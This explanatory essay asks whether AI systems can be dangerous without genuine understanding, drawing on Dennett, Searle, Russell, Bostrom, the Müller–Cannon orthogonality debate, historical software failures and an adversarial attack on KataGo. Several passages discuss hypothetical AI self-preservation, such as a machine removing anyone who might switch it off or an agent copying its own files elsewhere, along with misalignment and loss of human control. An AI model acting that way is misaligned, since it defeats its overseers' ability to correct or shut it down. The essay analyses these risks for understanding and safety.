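# Whether AI systems can be dangerous without genuine understanding

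## What do "understanding" and "danger" mean in this dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, hold conversations and carry out long tasks on computers, but people disagree about whether the systems understand any of it. Some argue that current AI only matches patterns in its training data, and infer that it cannot be very dangerous. Others reply that harm comes from what a system can do, whether or not it understands what it is doing. The two sides often mean different things by both "understanding" and "danger".

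Chess is the easiest place to see skill and understanding come apart, because nobody disputes the skill. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and won the last game of the match in 19 moves. Programs have improved a great deal since. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long account of how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from AI, put the best program of 2024 at 3643 on the Elo scale that chess uses for ratings. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. On those figures the program could expect to score about 98.8% against Carlsen at his peak. (The ratings come from separate lists, one for programs and one for people, so the percentage is rough.)

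Yet the program does not understand what a game is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), wrote that the one decision where this showed was whether to accept a draw, which the programs of the time could not judge. A human player who offers a draw or resigns is weighing the game against everything else in life, such as boredom, embarrassment or wanting dinner. The program has nothing else to weigh, so its human handlers or an arbitrary rule had to make that decision for it. A University of Notre Dame lecture makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after four hours of training, but still cannot work out how to make coffee.

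### Three senses of "understanding"

Inner understanding is a conscious grasp of what words and actions mean. The philosopher John Searle denied that computers understand anything in this sense. Functional understanding is an internal model of a subject that lets a system predict, explain and act correctly in unfamiliar conditions. It comes in degrees. Competence is reliable success at a task, whatever produces it.

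The chess program plainly has competence, and almost nobody credits it with inner understanding. It does have some functional understanding, because it works out the consequences of moves in positions that no player has ever reached, which a table of memorised answers could not do. But it models nothing beyond the board, and it explains even chess poorly. It can print the sequence of moves that punishes a mistake, but it cannot tell a beginner what the mistake was.

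A change of rules would help to tell competence from functional understanding. The former champion Bobby Fischer proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which would make almost all memorised openings useless. Take two players who win equally often at ordinary chess, one by rote and one by grasping how the pieces work together. The shuffle would ruin the first and merely inconvenience the second. (Dennett thought it far from clear whether people or machines would suffer more from it.)

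Systems with hardly any model at all are at the bottom of the scale. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (Garrido-Merchán and Blanco, 2022) describes an old-fashioned expert system, a program that answers questions from facts and rules an engineer typed in. Given the fact that a dog is an animal and the rule that every animal is a living being, it will name "dog" when a user asks for a living being. If the world changes, the answers stay the same until the engineer edits the rules. Newer systems learn from data and can adapt when retrained, but Garrido-Merchán and Blanco argue that they too can solve a problem without any grasp of what the data or the task means, so nobody needs to attribute understanding to a machine to explain what it does.

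They withhold only understanding "in the strong sense", which requires intuition as well as rules and is close to inner understanding, so they leave functional understanding open. Shah and colleagues use the word in the functional sense when they write that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has an "intuitive understanding" of proteins far beyond any human's. The two papers may not disagree about any facts, though they appear to contradict each other.

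Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds this pattern across the field. Behaviourists more or less equate understanding with successful performance. Functionalists ask whether the right internal processes produce the performance. A third school requires grounding, meaning that a system's internal symbols must connect to the world through perception or action. Because these tests differ, Geoffrey Hinton can hold that today's language models understand language as people do, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the same technology, says that current systems are not as smart as a house cat, cannot plan or reason well and do not understand the world.

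Nguyen concludes that differing philosophical assumptions drive these debates more than differing evidence does. That seems right for inner understanding, which has no agreed test. It is less convincing for functional understanding, because an experimenter can change the conditions and see whether performance holds up. Such tests often give odd results. Nguyen notes that AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems and yet have asserted that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mixture that researchers call jagged intelligence. A person who could solve those problems would never make that mistake. So neither success on hard problems nor failure on easy ones is a good guide to how a system will do on other tasks.

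### Competence without comprehension

The phrase people most often use here is Dennett's "competence without comprehension", from his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). It means success at a task by something that does not grasp what it does or why it works. Dennett took the idea from evolution. Dennett (2009), *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, quotes a critic who in 1868 summed up the theory of natural selection, with horror, as the claim that a perfect and beautiful machine can be made without anyone knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic described the theory accurately and was wrong only to be horrified. Organisms vary, the variants that work leave more offspring, and over enough generations the result looks designed although nothing designed it. Termites build elaborate mounds although "no architect termite" holds the plan, according to a line from the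 book that Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017) quotes.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, notes that people digest meals, grasp doorknobs and turn sound waves into sentences without knowing how they do it or why their bodies do it that way. The reasons come from natural selection, and the creature need not have them in mind. Dennett calls them free-floating reasons. For example, an antelope that leaps high in the air while fleeing a predator does not have to know the leap's purpose. Alan Turing provided the mechanical counterpart by showing that a mindless machine could do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

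Dennett also held that comprehension is itself built from many uncomprehending competences, which people who quote his phrase "competence without comprehension" tend to leave out. He described Kasparov's brain as a massively parallel search engine with very good methods for ignoring unpromising moves, and asked, "After all, what do neurons know about chess?" On this view, pointing out that a machine is only computing does not show that it fails to understand, since the same objection would apply to the parts of a brain. Dennett did advise against crediting an animal with comprehension when something simpler explains its behaviour, but that rule is about how to explain behaviour and does not help us decide what to fear.

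Nagel's main objection is to Dennett's view that conscious experience is a kind of useful illusion the brain produces for itself. Nagel replies that people are immediately aware of real experiences, which no account of neural machinery fully describes. Someone who sides with Dennett will doubt that inner understanding is anything more than a great deal of functional understanding, while those who agree with Nagel will say that a machine could have full functional understanding without any inner understanding.

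Dennett's phrase is now often used to support a view of danger that he did not hold. *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes the closing chapter of his 2017 book, where he says he is not worried about super-intelligent agents that will enslave humanity. He feared that people would overestimate what their machines comprehend and end up "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence". The danger in that scenario comes from the machines' lack of comprehension.

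### Language models, agents and world models

The present dispute centres on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable numerical weights. Developers train it to predict the next fragment of a passage. An algorithm measures the error in its predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

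The complaint that AI "only matches patterns" is persuasive because of this procedure, but knowing what a network learned to predict does not tell us what it had to pick up in order to predict it. A network that predicts the next move in written records of chess games would do better if it kept track of where the pieces stood. Nguyen notes that there is still debate over whether networks that play board games have even a partial model of the board.

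An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many actions in sequence towards a goal. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, the output comes back to the model as more text, and the model writes the next command. A bare LLM can do harm only through a reader who believes or follows what it wrote, whereas an agent changes things directly, and an early mistake feeds into every later step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, reported in February 2026 that agents could complete a variety of software engineering tasks with little oversight but could not yet manage the long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

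Planning involves a world model, which is information inside a system that it can use to predict the results of possible actions (theorists also have a stricter, formal definition). A chess program's world model is perfect because the rules determine which position follows each move. Almost nothing outside games is this predictable. An agent told to cut a company's computing bill has to predict what will break when it deletes a server, without a complete set of rules to work from. For a system that acts, functional understanding depends largely on how accurate its world model is and how much it covers.

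### Routes to harm, and scales of harm

Shah and colleagues sort the ways in which AI could do harm partly by asking who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse a person does: a hacker, say, has an AI system help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In a mistake nobody does. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid, does not know that one transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out. In misalignment the system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend, and this covers the case that worries people most, a system in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant it to have. (They add structural risks, which arise from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault.)

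Only the word "knowingly" separates the misaligned system from the mistaken one, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use it very broadly. It covers a model with an "instinctive" bias, and even a model whose training has convinced it that some harmful action is good. Knowing in this sense does not require consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws the boundary differently, grouping unreliability and loss of control together as malfunctions.

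How much a system must understand to be dangerous depends on how the harm comes about. In misuse, a person can supply the purpose and much of the plan, and can step in when the system gets stuck. In error, a lack of functional understanding often causes the harm, so it is a reason to expect danger rather than safety. A system has to hold the whole plan together without help only when it pursues an unintended goal on its own.

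Harm also varies in scale. Local damage, such as a burnt-out transmission line or a wiped database, is bad for those affected but can be repaired. Mass harm, such as a long failure of a national power grid or payment system, affects very large numbers of people, but society recovers from it. Catastrophe means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over events.

How AI causes harm affects how severe the harm is likely to be. Shah and colleagues judge that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, meaning harm to humanity as a whole. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made it extremely unlikely that human mistakes do harm on that scale, and that it should work about as well on AI. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it relies on people keeping AI out of positions where the stakes are extreme, a restraint Dennett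 doubted they would show. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misuse and misalignment could each end in catastrophe, and that many current methods for making AI follow its developers' goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, so their argument does not show that any present system could cause a catastrophe.

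### The two rival claims

One side holds that competence is enough for harm. If a system reliably succeeds at the tasks that bring about a harm, the harm can follow regardless of what the system understands. Bacteria, for example, can make people ill without understanding anything. This claim does not address which competences a system can acquire without understanding.

The other side argues that an AI system without understanding cannot plan coherently, and so cannot cause a catastrophe on its own. To cause one, it would have to carry out a long plan in the open world while people tried to stop it. It would keep meeting unfamiliar situations in which it had to predict what its actions would do, and predicting well in such situations is functional understanding. On this view, current systems have none, or far too little, and therefore cannot carry out such a plan.

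The two claims can both be true. The first is about harm in general, and its supporters usually mean that a machine can be dangerous without inner understanding. The second is only about catastrophe, and it is most plausible when "understanding" means the functional kind. It looks weak with the inner kind, since chess programs plan many moves ahead with no apparent inner life. A person could consistently believe that an agent without understanding might wreck a hospital's computer network and that no such agent could take lasting control from humanity.

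Some of those who take catastrophe most seriously accept part of the second argument. Shah and colleagues write that the main risks they plan for "depend on execution of complex plans, which requires reliable performance". They disagree with the sceptics about whether AI systems will become that reliable, and they see no principled reason for progress to stop at the human level. The main disagreement is therefore about how much functional understanding a long plan in the open world requires, and how much of it AI systems have or will soon have. The sceptical argument also covers only the system's own plans. Even if it is sound, it does not apply when a person with a catastrophic aim supplies the plan and the AI supplies the skills that person lacks.

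## Does a dangerous machine need a mind or real intentions?

John Searle denied that computers have any inner understanding. He argued that they therefore could not have motives, so a computer could never set out to destroy humanity of its own accord.

### The Chinese room

Searle's case against machine understanding rests on a thought experiment. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching some of the symbols with others. He knows no Chinese. People outside hand in symbols which, unknown to him, are questions. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, and the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. In a later version for Scientific American, he explained that the rule book is the program, the people who wrote it are the programmers,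 the baskets of symbols are the database, and he is the computer.

Searle still understands no Chinese, even though he does everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, or what philosophers call intentionality (a thought's being about something, such as rain). He accepted that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and in a letter to The New York Review of Books he denied ever holding that computers lack consciousness because they contain transistors rather than neurons.

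Many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion. David Chalmers holds that a system that copied a person's internal computational structure, as well as their outputs, would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. But for a discussion of danger, the useful part of the thought experiment is Searle's assumption that the room's answers are perfect.

### From no consciousness to no danger

Searle applied his view to the dangers of AI in "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, October 9, 2014), a review of two books. One was *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that people might build a machine far better than any human at virtually every intellectual task and then lose control of it.

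Searle argued that computation depends on human interpretation. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, a short online summary, repeats the review's example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4, an output that means nothing until a person interprets it. Searle calls such things "observer-relative" because they are what they are only if somebody treats them that way. Consciousness, by contrast, is observer-independent, since a person in pain is in pain whatever anybody else thinks. The philosopher John Preston points out that this goes further than the Chinese room. If the symbols themselves are observer-relative, nobody could discover that an object is a computer, because it counts as one only once someone has given it that role.

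Searle argued that consciousness is a biological phenomenon caused by particular brain processes, and that computation does not supply it. He also argued that ordinary psychological words apply only to conscious things. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes his example of chess. Garry Kasparov has to be conscious that a knight threatens his queen in order to play chess. Deep Blue was conscious of nothing when it beat him, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess. A superintelligent computer would likewise have no beliefs or desires, and therefore no malice. He concluded that the prospect of such computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves, is not a real danger".

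The words "all by themselves" limit Searle's claim. He said that for many purposes the right behaviour is enough, and asked of a computer that can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" He could also easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. He ruled out only a machine that turns on people for reasons of its own. Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, found the review convincing. He wrote in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our tables and chairs.

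Levine noticed that Searle had not addressed the objection that consciousness might simply emerge once information processing becomes complex enough. Levine replied by asking why, in that case, a mouse can feel fear and his laptop cannot. The question is reasonable, but it only returns the burden of proof to those who believe in emergence. A more serious problem is that Searle concludes that machines without motives pose no danger, which does not follow even if he is right about consciousness.

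### Does the behaviour need a mind behind it?

Searle's concession that a nonconscious computer can fly an airliner weakens his conclusion, because such a computer can also fly one into a mountain. He could correctly answer that this would be an accident and not an uprising, but the crash would kill the passengers either way.

In Searle's Chinese room, a man who understands no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book. Suppose the questions ask how to run a chemical plant, and his answers go straight to the valves. He does not know that there is a plant. If the rule book is as good as Searle assumes, he will run the plant as well as a Chinese-speaking engineer would, and if someone has written it to cause an explosion, he will cause one. Searle designed the thought experiment to show that perfect performance does not require understanding, so he cannot use the lack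 of understanding as a reason to expect the performance to be harmless.

Chalmers (2010) had addressed Searle's objection in *The Singularity*, four years before Searle's review appeared. He was asking whether machines might design better machines until they far surpassed people, and he measured intelligence purely by a system's behaviour, meaning its physical outputs. He wrote that if those outputs are superintelligent, they will transform the rest of the world whether or not the system is conscious. Under this stipulated definition, a lack of consciousness does not count against the possibility of such a system. That is enough to answer Searle, though it gives no reason to think that anyone will ever build one.

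The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied directly to Searle's review in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014). He wrote that the danger of AI lies in what it does, and that Google had gone to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe although nobody suspected the cars of malice. He also attacked Searle's remark that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". His main point doesn't depend on this criticism, which is a little unfair because Searle was discussing the project of building an artificial brain, where the goal is to reproduce the inner processes. The remark would be absurd as a claim about safety, but Searle's concession about planes and cars suggests he did not mean it as one.

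Whether a machine is dangerous depends little on the philosophy of mind, as Luciano Floridi, the other author under review, shows. He agrees with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything, and calls them no cleverer than a toaster. Yet in an angry letter to The New York Review of Books, he said that the pressing problem is what our surroundings increasingly enable these systems to do. He argued that people have reshaped the world to suit software, so software can replace them at task after task without understanding the work.

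### Where would the machine's goal come from?

A better argument for Searle's side is that Bostrom's scenario, unlike a plane crash, seems to involve a motive, because the machine gathers resources and resists anyone who tries to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the argument without relying on consciousness. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He traced human despots' urge to dominate to natural selection and saw no reason for an engineered system to share it. Searle died in September 2025, and writers still use his work to draw similar distinctions. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025), for example, uses intentionality and the Chinese room to distinguish what AI computes from what people think.

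Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written widely on AI risk, wrote in a reply that MIRI quotes that his worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By the quality of a decision he means the expected utility of its outcome. A human designer presumably chooses the utility function, which gives each outcome a score, but the function will probably leave out things that people care about.

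Russell points out that when a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, with k less than n, it will often push the unconstrained variables to extreme values. For example, a machine might run a power station with an objective that counts only electricity. If the station produces 1,000 + 2h megawatts when it warms a river by h degrees, and h can be anywhere from 0 to 20, the machine will choose h = 20. It will do so without any dislike of fish, because each extra degree yields two more megawatts and the objective does not count fish.

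His other point is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. A follower of Searle will object to the word "prefer", but the same pattern appears in a program that nobody credits with preferences. The chess program AlphaZero protects its queen, although its designers gave it no rule to do so, because positions without the queen tend to be lost. MIRI makes the related point that Deep Blue beats its opponent whether we say it has "beliefs" and "plans" or translate those words into descriptions of the board positions it tends to bring about.

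This is also MIRI's answer to Pinker. He is right that intelligence does not determine a system's final goal, but systems with different final goals may still take similar intermediate steps. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only aim is to calculate the digits of pi would still have a use for unlimited computing hardware, and a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. MIRI compares such a machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors extinct without hating them. Bostrom had written in a footnote that he assumed nothing about whether a superintelligent machine would have "true intentionality". He thought, contrary to Searle, that it could, but that the matter was irrelevant to his concerns. MIRI fairly complains that Searle's review never mentions the footnote.

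Pinker's argument still has some force, though. Russell's claim covers only *sufficiently capable* systems, and a system can't act to avoid its own shutdown unless it represents shutdown as a possible event. AlphaZero doesn't try to stay switched on, however well it plays, because no chess move affects the power supply. Self-preservation would also do little to help a program that answers one question and stops. The argument for danger applies to systems that choose among a wide range of actions in the world to bring about some lasting result.

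MIRI also concedes something that could rescue Searle's conclusion. Nobody knows what consciousness does for people, so we cannot rule out that a machine would need something like it to plan as well as we do. If so, unconscious machines would be safe from uprisings because they were bad at planning. That would be an empirical finding about competence, and Searle gave no evidence for it. (Whether a lack of functional understanding stops a machine from planning is a different matter, with evidence of its own.)

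### A model that only plays a part

Searle was writing before the current language models, which in one way make his point about motives look stronger. When a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being shut down, an obvious explanation is that people have written many stories about machines that fear shutdown, and a model trained on human writing can produce another without feeling fear.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the behavior of language models as role play, but they do not find this reassuring, because a model that only plays a character bent on survival can still act as that character would. A chatbot playing that character only produces unsettling text, much as an actor playing a poisoner pours only water. An agent with real tools may issue a command that copies the model's files to another computer, and the command will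 run whether or not anybody meant it.

A model playing a role, however, may switch characters when the text in front of it changes, whereas a person who fears death will go on fearing it. This is some reason to doubt that a model playing a villain would stick to one scheme for weeks. It also means that one test with no sign of hostility doesn't show that a model will never be hostile, since a different prompt may bring out a different character.

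### Would a machine that clever keep a stupid goal?

Searle thought machines had too little mind to be dangerous. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon come close to the opposite view, that a machine intelligent enough to threaten everyone would also be intelligent enough to question its goal. Their paper *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) examines the standard argument that AI could lead to human extinction, which they reconstruct with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, even one as trivial as making as many paperclips as possible.

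Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each. A machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to an end that somebody else has fixed. An argument is invalid if its main word changes meaning between premises, so they try each meaning in both.

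If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, it includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to ask whether it was worth doing, and a superintelligent machine should be at least as able to question its own goals. If the word means instrumental intelligence throughout, superhuman systems already exist in chess and Go, and they do not threaten anyone because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, such a system would have to widen its "frame", its sense of what is relevant, to include bank accounts, power supplies and human opponents. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

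Müller and Cannon argue that a machine that can reason about threats to its goal has no obvious reason to stop short of questioning the goal itself. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear AI assume that this program could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but could never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

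The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote the best reply. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates being able to consider a thought from coming to accept it. A superintelligent Go machine can certainly consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" for this machine just means games won, the statement is false, and greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept false statements. (His comparison is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.)

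Häggström then describes how a machine would reflect on its goal. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is its present one, so it compares how many paperclips each choice would lead to, and nearly always keeps making paperclips. Häggström finds exceptions, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips. Since even this reflection serves the existing goal, Häggström counts it as instrumental intelligence, and he concludes that both premises can use this one meaning of intelligence.

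Häggström admits that his reply depends on "better" having no meaning apart from what an agent already aims at. The paperclip machine would change its goal if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it is true, but he grants that his defence is slightly circular, because he assumed from the start that a stable final goal is possible. Even if the Tall Order were true, it would not guarantee anyone's safety, which would depend on what morality required. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

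Häggström shows that a mind could reflect on a bad goal and keep it, so Müller and Cannon have not found a contradiction in the case for extinction risk. But he does not show that real systems will have a single, clear goal to protect. He suspects that people may have no final goals, and that our confusion about what we want makes us easy to influence. A model trained on human writing might be confused in the same way, in which case reflection could change its aims, though not necessarily for the better. Neither side's argument depends on whether the machine is conscious, and their practical disagreement is smaller than their philosophical one. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design it or use it badly.

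### What Searle's argument does settle

If Searle was right about consciousness, then no computer running a program has ever been malicious in the strict sense, because malice includes a wish to hurt someone. Malicious people are dangerous partly because they look for another route when one is blocked. A chess program does the same when its opponent blocks its first route, even though it has no wishes. So we can infer very little about how hard a machine will be to stop from its lack of malice.

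Müller and Cannon give the two standard conditions for holding someone morally responsible. The first concerns what the agent knew or should have known, and the second requires that the agent could respond to reasons, including moral ones. If knowing requires consciousness, as Searle believed, then a computer cannot meet the first condition, and the blame for whatever it does belongs to the people who built it, deployed it or gave it instructions. Accident investigators would need the machine's "intentions" only as evidence of what it was likely to do and what its makers should have foreseen.

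Consciousness matters most to how we ought to treat the machine. MIRI argues by analogy that we can predict what a bear will do, and keep out of its way, without settling whether it is conscious, but that the answer affects how we should treat it. Searle's view, if correct, would make one safety measure simpler, because the people in charge of a computer could switch it off whenever they were in doubt without wronging it.

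## How much harm can software do when it understands nothing at all?

Computer worms, programs that route share orders and satellite alarms have all caused serious harm or come close to it, and nobody thinks they understand anything. They are a clearer test than chatbots of whether software can be dangerous without understanding, because someone could argue that a chatbot understands a little.

### A worm that copied itself too often

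On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet, which was then mainly a network for researchers and linked about 60,000 computers. He wanted to show how weak the network's security was, and he designed the worm to use little computing time so that nobody would notice it. *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), the federal appeals court ruling in his case, describes the rule that caused the trouble. When the worm reached a computer, it checked for an existing copy and installed itself if there was none. If there was one, it was supposed to leave, because multiple copies would slow the machine and make the worm easier to detect. But Morris expected other programmers to block the worm by making their computers always report that they had a copy, so he had it install itself anyway every seventh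 time it got that response.

Leaving an extra copy after one check in seven would have been cautious enough if the worm had checked each computer only a few times. Seven checks leave about one extra copy, and 700 leave about a hundred. Morris greatly underestimated the number of checks. He had also expected shutdowns to clear out copies, but people typically shut a machine down only every week or two, and new copies arrived much faster than that. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres became too slow to use or crashed.

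The first reports of the Morris worm came in at 9 p.m., and by early the next morning it had infected thousands of machines, according to GAO (1989), the audit office that reports to Congress. The press figure of 6,000 came from an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT, extrapolated to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000, and gave a very rough cost estimate of $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased them, or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks. The harm stayed modest because Morris had not set out to destroy anything, and a more destructive program would have needed no more understanding than his did.

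A jury convicted Morris. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended to do damage as well as to break in. The Second Circuit disagreed and upheld his conviction, even though he had not intended the damage and his program was not designed to cause it.

### Four million trades from 212 orders

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained the cause in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, Knight's router filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. An older function, Power Peg, had once done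 this, using a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the software switch that had once started Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, so on August 1 the switch started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg could not detect when an order was full, and the part of Knight's system that recorded this did not pass it on to the router. The router generated more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%.

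The people in charge did not understand what was happening either. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Once trading had started, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This was a natural response after a recent update, but it started Power Peg on those servers too. The system had no automatic way to halt the router. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

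### Five missiles that did not exist

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, attribute the reports to sunlight, though they call this a guess. The satellites looked for the infrared glow of a missile's exhaust, and the Soviets aimed them at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun could line up with the satellite and the American missile fields so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. As different clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches.

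Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that checked these warnings. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, his orders were to pass a warning up the chain of command. He judged that the alarm was false because he believed the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellite technology, and that the more reliable ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Petrov could reject a reading that the satellite system could not, because the system modelled only what a launch looks like from space, while he also had a model of why a government would order one.

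It is hard to say how close this came to war. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone automatically to the Soviet General Staff, which seems to have been calling Petrov for more information. They don't know who could have ordered a launch at that time, and other officers might have stopped the process if Petrov had not. Leaving the decision to a person also doesn't guarantee a good one. Less than four weeks earlier, the Soviets had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and said they had thought it was a military plane.

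### What the harm depended on

Knight's faulty code had been on its servers for seven years without hurting anyone. It became dangerous when it started running in a system with direct access to the stock exchanges. On a test computer, the same endless loop would only have filled up a log file. An AI agent that holds a company's passwords has this kind of direct access from the start. Speed mattered as much, since a clerk who had lost count of an order would have placed only a handful of unwanted trades before a colleague noticed. The worm copied itself, so releasing it from one machine at MIT was enough to affect sites across the country. The satellite system, which did not copy itself or control any weapon, was dangerous only because people might act on its output. They would have had to act quickly, since even the new satellites promised perhaps 30 minutes' warning of an attack.

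The damage was limited because none of these programs could adapt once people responded. By late on November 3, researchers at Berkeley had posted repairs for the software flaws that the worm exploited, and by the evening of November 4 most sites had removed it. Many sites had disconnected from the network, which kept out the removal instructions as well as the worm. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but it got stuck in the traffic that the worm had created. People still stopped the worm in two days because it kept doing the same thing. Morris had made its code hard to detect and read to slow people down, but he had fixed all its precautions in advance, and the worm could not revise its every-seventh-time rule when machines began to crash. Knight's router did nothing to resist its operators either, and ran for 45 minutes only because they took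 that long to stop it.

A program's inability to adapt limits its harm only when people can respond before the harm is done. A two-day response was quick enough for a worm that destroyed nothing, but 45 minutes was far too slow for Knight, and no repair would have helped after a nuclear launch. In 1983 the safeguard was a person who had to make a judgement before anything irreversible happened.

J. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing, shares Searle's view that computers understand nothing. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could supersede humanity, he argues that computers also lack consciousness and mathematical insight, and so will never match every human faculty. He still accepts that AI may threaten humanity's future. He fears that poorly designed autonomous weapons, fighting each other without human intervention,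 could quickly turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe, and he thinks they could do this because they are not intelligent in the way people are.

The 1983 alarm suggests how that might happen. If an automatic rule had taken Petrov's place and treated five reported launches as an attack, sunlight on clouds could have triggered a response. Such an escalation would require governments to give weapons that much authority, and Bishop does not estimate how likely it is.

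Bishop also expects machines to keep improving at particular tasks. In another essay, excerpted on the blog Afflictor, he predicts that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than that system alone. If he is right, a malicious person with a capable AI system is more dangerous than the same system acting alone.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

The worm, the router and the satellite alarm were all very simple at the point where they failed. Programs that play the board game Go show how a gap in understanding affects an extremely capable system. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, plays far better than any professional.

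Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo. While planning its moves, it could query KataGo's neural network about any position, but it could not see the network's weights. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, and then to capture the whole ring. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

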